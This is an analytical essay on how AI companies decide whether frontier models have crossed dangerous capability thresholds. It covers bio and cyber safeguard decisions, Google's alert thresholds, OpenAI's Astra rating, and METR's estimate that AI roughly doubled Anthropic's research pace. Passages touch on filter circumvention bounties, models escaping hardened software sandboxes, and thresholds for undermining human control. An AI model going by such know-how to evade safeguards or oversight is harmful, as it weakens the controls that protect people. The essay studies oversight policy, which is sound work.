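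Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs would stay arguable has held up well in the nine years since his essay. Naam published his case against the time-horizon trend the day after Kinniment and colleagues reported further rapid progress. Inside access doesn't settle the matter either. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence on whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

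Some of Yudkowsky's details look worse. He imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. AI has been able to do that for years, and sceptics now point to its poor judgment in open-ended work. This is a better argument because it rests on data, though he would probably call it the old argument with a new example. According to Newsroom America, models fell short of people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky also expected the timing of AGI to stay about as unclear as it was in 2017. Forecasters still disagree about it, but they now have measured trends and a record of past errors, and some of their one-year forecasts have been close.

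Grace was right that people would act without a shared signal. OpenAI restricted Astra while it was still unsure of the danger, under rules written beforehand. That is close to the kind of alarm she said people could build. Her examples are less reassuring about speed, since gradual concern takes time to spread. She admits that this process isn't obviously adequate for AI, and it would be far too slow if the company in the earlier table had only 27 days to spare.

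The fire alarm argument therefore counts against waiting for an unspecified event that will convince everyone, but not against waiting for a particular test on a particular date. Yudkowsky suggests that someone unsure which she is doing should imagine that everyone already agreed on her probability and on the right response to it. If acting would then feel easy, she is waiting for other people to agree, and more evidence won't help.

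### Between acting and waiting

A company can often buy some of the benefit of acting without paying the full cost. Take the case in which late safeguards avert only 40% of the loss, so waiting costs 16 and acting now costs 14. Suppose the company spends 2 of the 10 units now on planning, hiring and practice, and the other 8 only if the test is positive. If the preparation lets late safeguards avert 70% of the loss, the expected cost is

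2 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.16 × 30 + 0.04 × 100 = 12.7

which beats both. The preparation has to raise the share averted to at least 62% to be better than acting now, so a plan that nobody has rehearsed may not be enough.

Tewari reaches a similar conclusion about businesses. A pilot is better than simply waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. The skills also have to carry over to the full system. A company that practises running its filters on a small model with a few friendly users may learn little about running them for millions of strangers.

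Some preparation takes very little time. Yudkowsky advises anyone who plans to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best current plan, and to publish it. He had noticed that people who intended to donate to his institute "next year" often still intended to a year later.

Companies can fall into the same habit, so a staged commitment should say what happens at each stage and when. For example, a company might start monitoring today, order the safeguards if the March test is positive, and halt the release if a second test confirms the result. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the March test is late or inconclusive, so that it can't use the delay as an excuse to put off the decision. If the safeguards are justified at its current probability estimate and there is no time for another test, the sensible default is to order them.

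The company can also pay for a better test. Returning to the case in which late safeguards avert 60%, the table compares three improvements.

| Improvement | Expected cost of waiting | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | |
| False positives fall from 10% to 5% | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| The test catches 95% of real cases instead of 80% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| The result comes sooner, so safeguards avert 70% | 11.2 | 1.6 |

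Halving the false positives is worth much less than getting the same result sooner or catching most of the cases the test now misses, because the company loses only 10 units from each false positive. Of those two, getting the result sooner is worth slightly more. An AI company could do this by testing models during training instead of just before release, or by giving outside testers access earlier.

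## How AI companies decide that a capability threshold is crossed

Earlier testing helps only if the company has already decided what it must do in response to a result. The largest AI companies have written such rules as if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

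An if-then commitment doesn't depend on a forecast of when a capability will arrive. People who expect AI to give real help with biological weapons next year can agree today with people who expect it in 2045 on what a company should do when that happens. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a way to handle risks that didn't exist when it wrote the policy but could appear quickly.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models before May 2025 ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 is for models that could give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction. It requires safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet say what safeguards much stronger models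 would need.

A company is supposed to run tests, compare the results with the threshold and act accordingly. The comparison is difficult because the thresholds describe abilities in words, and the tests often leave the company unsure whether a model has those abilities.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the likelihood and size of harm. Older industries use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

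Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to rely on these thresholds alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first and using it to set the capability threshold. The company models how its system could cause harm, then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

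Few companies appear to have taken this route, judging by their cyber thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared these thresholds and found that they are typically not based on specific threats.

| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically |
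| Amazon | Critical | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
| Microsoft | High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds contains a number, and they differ in substance. A model that lets a moderately skilled person find new flaws could be Critical at Amazon but only High at OpenAI. OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to find and exploit flaws without human help or to carry out new kinds of attack. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so deciding whether a model has crossed it requires an estimate of what attackers would do, in addition to tests of the model. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had set no threshold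 for it.

### From expert judgments to a risk estimate

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose filling this gap with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network breaks a risk into linked events and gives each event a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Some of the probabilities can come from test results, and experts estimate the rest. They apply the method to phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. A much smaller network with invented numbers is enough to show how the method works.

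| Question | Experts' probability |
|---|---|
| Can the model write convincing personal messages in bulk? | 60% |
| Will criminals adopt it widely? | 50% if it can, 10% if it can't |
| Will email filters fall behind? | 30% |
| Will yearly phishing losses rise by $1 billion? | If criminals adopt it: 40% if filters fall behind, 5% if they keep up. If they don't adopt it: 1% |

The chance of wide adoption is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. If criminals do adopt the model, the chance of the billion-dollar rise is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. The overall risk is therefore

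0.34 × 0.155 + 0.66 × 0.01 = 5.9%

Suppose the risk threshold is 5%. The risk rises to 8.3% if a test shows that the model can write the messages and falls to 2.5% if it shows that the model can't, so the ability to write them is a sensible capability threshold. The company can also use the network to help choose the safeguard. If it helps email providers improve their filters, and this cuts the chance that filters fall behind from 30% to 10%, the risk from a capable model drops to 4.8%, just below the risk threshold.

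However, tests of the model inform only the first row. If an expert lowers the 40% in the last row to 10%, the risk from a capable model is 3.8% and the company needs no new safeguard. The network lets an outsider see which guess the decision depends on and dispute it, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

### The burden of proof

Tests and estimates leave doubt, so the decision often depends on how a company handles uncertainty. It can wait to act until someone has shown that the model has the capability, or act unless someone has ruled the capability out.

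Suppose experts agree that a model is dangerous if it would solve at least 40% of all tasks of a certain kind, and a company tests it on 100 of them. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points, so the company can't be sure of the true rate.

| Solved out of 100 | 95% interval for the true rate | Act once shown | Act unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17% to 33% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
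| 35 | 26% to 44% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 55 | 45% to 65% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

A result of 35 solved tasks can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the company's rule requires ruling the danger out or showing that it exists. The result does neither, because the interval extends above 40% but lies mostly below it.

The two rules also give companies different reasons to test. Under the first, a company with a small or careless test rarely has to act, because its results are seldom conclusive. Under the second, a company with inconclusive results has to pay for safeguards, so it might willingly pay for a larger test. If it ran 300 more tasks, for a total of 400, and the model again solved 35%, the interval would end just below 40%, and the company could skip the safeguards.

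Ruling out an ability is harder than showing that a model has it, because a failed test may only reflect poor tools or instructions. OpenAI describes its test results as lower bounds for this reason. A company that wants to rule out an ability therefore also has to show that its testers tried hard enough to draw it out.

Suppose "shown" means a probability of at least 95% and "ruled out" means one below 5%. Requiring safeguards unless a capability is ruled out, rather than only once it is shown, then lowers the action threshold from 95% to 5%. Under the cost-loss rule, waiting for 95% makes sense only when the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they would prevent.

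When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that its policy required the stronger safety standard unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the capability threshold. For most abilities, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead treats a model's risk as acceptable if the company's assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed levels. The framework makes an exception for stealth and situational awareness, where a model reaches the level if Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control.

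### The biological decisions of 2025

Anthropic's rule first required the stronger safeguards in May 2025, when the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds to the reasons the company gave at launch. Some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched at the same time, had improved less and stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so a company that waits for an answer before adding safeguards will tend to act most slowly when a model is close to the threshold.

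The safeguards were mostly narrow. Separate AI models scanned users' inputs and Opus 4's outputs, and blocked a small range of material related to biological weapons. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways around these filters. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's large weights. The company still had to rule out the need for ASL-4, and concluded that it could.

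OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. OpenAI applied the safeguards for High anyway. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who said a release without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

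The test results were mixed. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the system outscored at least four-fifths of PhD experts, but it did not beat the experts' combined answers. It did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could considerably help people who have laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

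OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and each new one was only slightly better. If each of five successive models gives a novice 10% more help than the one before, the fifth gives 61% more than the starting point, though no single comparison looks alarming. A company that checks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last may therefore never act.

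*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5, released that August, the same rating for the same reason.

### What the novice trial found

The same summer, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included the Opus 4 series, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

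The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

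Less strict measures favoured AI. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success.

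If "significant help" means doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial doesn't show that mid-2025 models gave it, but the 13% probability that they did is too high to rule it out. Even after the largest trial of its kind, the decision still depends on where a company places the burden of proof. A company that waits for proof of danger would have left the safeguards off, while one that acts unless it can rule out the danger would have kept them on.

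The study's results make a large effect less likely. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double success on the core tasks, but the central estimates are well below that. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The 2025 decisions now seem more likely to have been false alarms than they did at the time.

Neither company had these results when it decided, and they aren't enough to call the decisions mistakes. The trial measured ordinary volunteers, 40% of whom never showed the AI a picture of their work, while the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their success rates can't be read as the chance of completing a real project.

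Such trials also take too long to guide a launch. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Anthropic says the results of laboratory research it has supported remain ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time a study is done.

### Alarms set below the danger level

A company that can't tell in time whether a model has crossed a threshold can set its trigger lower. Google DeepMind (2024) did this in the first version of its framework with "early warning evaluations" that it would run often enough to notice a model approaching a dangerous level. The current version has an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually includes safeguards.

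A company has to set its alarm far enough below the dangerous level to allow for the progress models could make before the next test and any ability that testers missed. Suppose the company tests every 90 days, defines the dangerous level as a certain time horizon, and expects horizons to double every 131 days. Models would then gain about 0.7 doublings between tests. If a determined user could get another 0.6 doublings out of the model, the alarm has to be 1.3 doublings below the dangerous level, or about 40% of it. If horizons double every 89 days, the alarm has to be at about a third of the dangerous level. It has to be lower still if safeguards take months to build.

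Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for this safety buffer. It may also move a threshold if a model reaches it but remains far from the critical level and poses acceptable risks. This is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company move a threshold because it is inconvenient.

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that a model crossed the alert threshold for Google's cyberattack capability level without reaching the level itself. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same and that safeguards remained active.

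In April 2026 Google also added "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier, dropping the Low and Medium levels from its framework and keeping High and Critical. Low and Medium triggered little, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that they had helped people see how dangerous a model was on a continuous scale. Without them, outsiders lose the warning they would get from seeing a model move from Low to Medium, and may first learn of the danger when the company announces that a model has reached High or Critical.

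### The first Critical rating

OpenAI's cyber ratings for its models rose quickly in 2026. The company first treated a model as High in February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, released in March. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it restricted the model before establishing whether it had reached that level.

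This time the answer came in 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) lays out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

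Cyber ability was easier to assess than biological ability, mainly because the thresholds describe different things. OpenAI's Critical cyber level concerns what the model can do by itself, so a working attack on a test computer is close to proof that the model has reached it. Its High biological level concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, and measuring that takes people, a laboratory and months.

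OpenAI still had to use judgment, because the Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the expert-led examples in the announcement cover a browser and an operating system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and testing cyber thresholds can be difficult.

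The rating changed how OpenAI released the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with attacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned customers that its monitors might sometimes block legitimate work.

### Companies as their own judges

In all these cases, the company that wrote the threshold also ran or commissioned the tests and interpreted the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's current framework, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young.

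Critics also complain that companies don't say how sure they have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it generally specifies no level of assurance for its safeguards. The ratings have the same problem, since "we cannot rule it out" gives no probability. A later post, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that OpenAI's security standard for High models is so vague that no outsider could show that the company had failed to meet it.

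Companies can also change the rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the structure of its framework with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google published four versions of its framework in less than two years. OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025 and announced after the Astra tests that it would revise it again.

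Some safety requirements depend on what competitors release. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google's framework makes a similar allowance when an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already public. If every company uses such an allowance, the least careful developer's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

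Anthropic has given the fullest reply, admitting that its thresholds turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action. It also says that one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels, citing a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

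The burden of proof was easier to accept at ASL-3 because, according to Anthropic, the company could adopt those safeguards at reasonable cost, even if the danger was only a possibility. A company that applied the same rule at the next level might have to stop development over a danger it couldn't confirm or rule out. Changing the rule may be honest in that situation, but it also means the company abandoned the rule before it became hard to follow.

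OpenAI replies that its framework is a "living document" that should improve as the company learns. An internal group reviews each model's test results and safeguards, and the company brought in outside biologists to test ChatGPT agent. This reply has some merit, because a threshold from 2023 can be a poor guide to a model from 2026, and a company that could never correct its thresholds would probably write vaguer ones to begin with. But a company could keep the freedom to revise its thresholds and still apply the old ones to any model it had already begun testing. It could also publish the probability behind each rating, which outsiders could score once the outcome was known.

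The companies' best defence is that they took precautions with Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra without proof that the models had crossed a threshold. The precautions for Astra delayed training and release. Outsiders should be careful about how much they infer from this record, because companies announce their precautions but may give only a line in a technical document to a borderline model they decide is safe. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 has had much less scrutiny than its decision to apply ASL-3.

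Outside review would help with those quiet decisions. Anthropic's new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. In some circumstances, independent experts must review a version with few or no redactions, though Anthropic chooses the experts. When the policy took effect, Anthropic said its models at the time didn't require such a review, but that it was running trials of the process.

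## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and both reviews dealt with the threshold at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans stronger precautions for that point because other dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. No set of test problems can show whether the threshold has been reached, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI's help.

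### How Anthropic worded the threshold

In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean that models would improve twice as fast, and others that each researcher would get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant models would improve twice as fast.

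The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and no longer mentions those years. A company can meet the threshold in two ways under this wording. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress could speed up enough to pass a test with three parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help.
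- It must be plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from automated research, and not from more staff or computing power.
- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate therefore brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

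None of the three parts includes a probability. "Plausible" and "likely" at least suggest one, but a company could "expect" something it considers just over 50% likely or nearly certain.

In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if the overall pace of progress held steady, even if it would have been much slower without AI. AI might then only be making up for fading progress from other sources. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

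### Two risk reports

In its February risk report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR accepted that conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

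METR also raised the more basic problem that Anthropic had argued mainly about full automation, when AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR asked for more leading indicators, measures that show a change early. It agreed that the risk was very low, largely on the basis of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. According to Benzinga's summary of the public version, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, and AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating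 than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

METR also read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

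The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have thought there was little chance that research was already twice as fast. The private version implies a chance below 50% but too high to ignore. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

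### The first two filings

By the autumn, Anthropic was publishing estimates of the speed-up with its new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its late-September safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later document for a smaller Haiku model.

On October 26 Anthropic filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public, which discloses the company's risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with its two later amendments. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had already missed one in this way, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

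### What METR found inside the company

Three days later METR published the results of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to test those models itself.

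Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if someone can state the goal clearly and check the result. The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

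| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Changing the assumed distribution produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

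METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 figure is the misleading one.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and faster individual work doesn't translate directly into faster progress, since researchers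 may still have to wait for a training run.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A rough calculation shows how much the hidden evidence may matter. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose a forecaster starts with a central guess of 1.2 times and a 2% chance of 2 times or more. If she sees only the main index result and applies Bayes' rule, her central estimate rises to about 1.6 and her chance of 2 or more to only 7%. She would therefore need to see much more evidence than the index, or trust that METR had seen it, to agree that the pace had about doubled.

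Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that the threshold addresses. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't publish a probability that it had crossed the threshold, since a competitor would learn very little from it.

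### Whether 1.9 counts as 2

A central estimate just below 2 can't settle whether the true figure is above 2. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, reaching 2.8 at the top of the 95% interval, the typical error in the logarithm is

ln(2.8/1.9) / 1.96 = 0.198

and 2 is ln(2/1.9)/0.198, or 0.26, typical errors above the estimate. The probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 40%.

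Whether 40% is enough to treat the threshold as crossed depends on the burden of proof. It falls just short if a company acts only when a danger is more likely than not, but it is enough if the company acts unless it can rule the danger out. If showing a danger takes a probability of 95% and ruling it out takes 5%, then with this much uncertainty in both directions, any central estimate between about 1.4 and 2.8 does neither. Anthropic's private estimate in August and METR's main estimates in November were all in that range.

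The policy also uses a different baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule uses the fastest extended period before AI helped significantly. The fastest period is normally faster than an average, and METR noted that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025. If the policy's baseline were 15% faster than METR's, the pace would have to reach 2.3 on METR's scale to meet the threshold.

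Attribution raises a similar problem. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets this requirement. But Anthropic's public statement in August was about whether AI had made research twice as fast as it would be without AI. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, the total pace must reach 2.25 times the baseline before AI alone accounts for a doubling, because 80% of the 1.25 increase is 1.

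The next table gives the chance of passing each version. The chance for METR's overall judgment is based on an assumed central estimate of 2, with a 10% chance that the figure is below 1.3 and a 10% chance that it is above 3.

| What has to double | Pace needed on METR's scale | Chance, from the index | Chance, from METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, against METR's baseline | 2.0 | 40% | 50% |
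| Progress, against a baseline 15% faster | 2.3 | 17% | 33% |
| Progress due to AI alone | 2.25 | 20% | 36% |

These probabilities are illustrative, since METR published neither a full probability distribution nor a figure for the policy's baseline. They still show that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the measurements. None of them rules out or establishes that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

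METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, applied the policy's own threshold to an earlier date and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR still agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. These judgments are consistent because METR regards the threshold as an early warning, set below the dangerous level.

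### The case that Anthropic had already crossed it

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence, came to a firmer conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argued on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She reasoned that the policy sets the threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, and that METR had found both the doubling and a plausible link to AI.

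She also thinks the doubling means more than people assume, because researchers control only part of what makes models better. In Anthropic's own example, if computing power still grows threefold a year, a total gain of 81-fold requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms instead of a threefold one. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter about equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same computing power then takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Using a range of assumptions, she gets 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up.

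Her figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because hers depends on assumed inputs and theirs came from emoji votes. If labour mattered more than experiments, a much smaller speed-up of researchers would be enough.

Cotra's argument about AI's role is well supported, since the policy requires only that this role be plausible. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the third part of the test. Her case for the doubling is weaker. She treats METR's "about twice" as meeting the policy's standard, but the policy uses a stricter baseline, and the index's best estimate was slightly below 2.

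Google DeepMind had reported a different result about itself in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This doesn't contradict METR, because one company can speed up while another doesn't, but it shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a measurable acceleration. Claude's large share of Anthropic's code is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has reached the threshold. The evidence about Google became less clear in late November, when The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

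### The determination of November 10

On November 9, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The next day, in the second amendment to its share filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

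The two statements can both be true because Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough.

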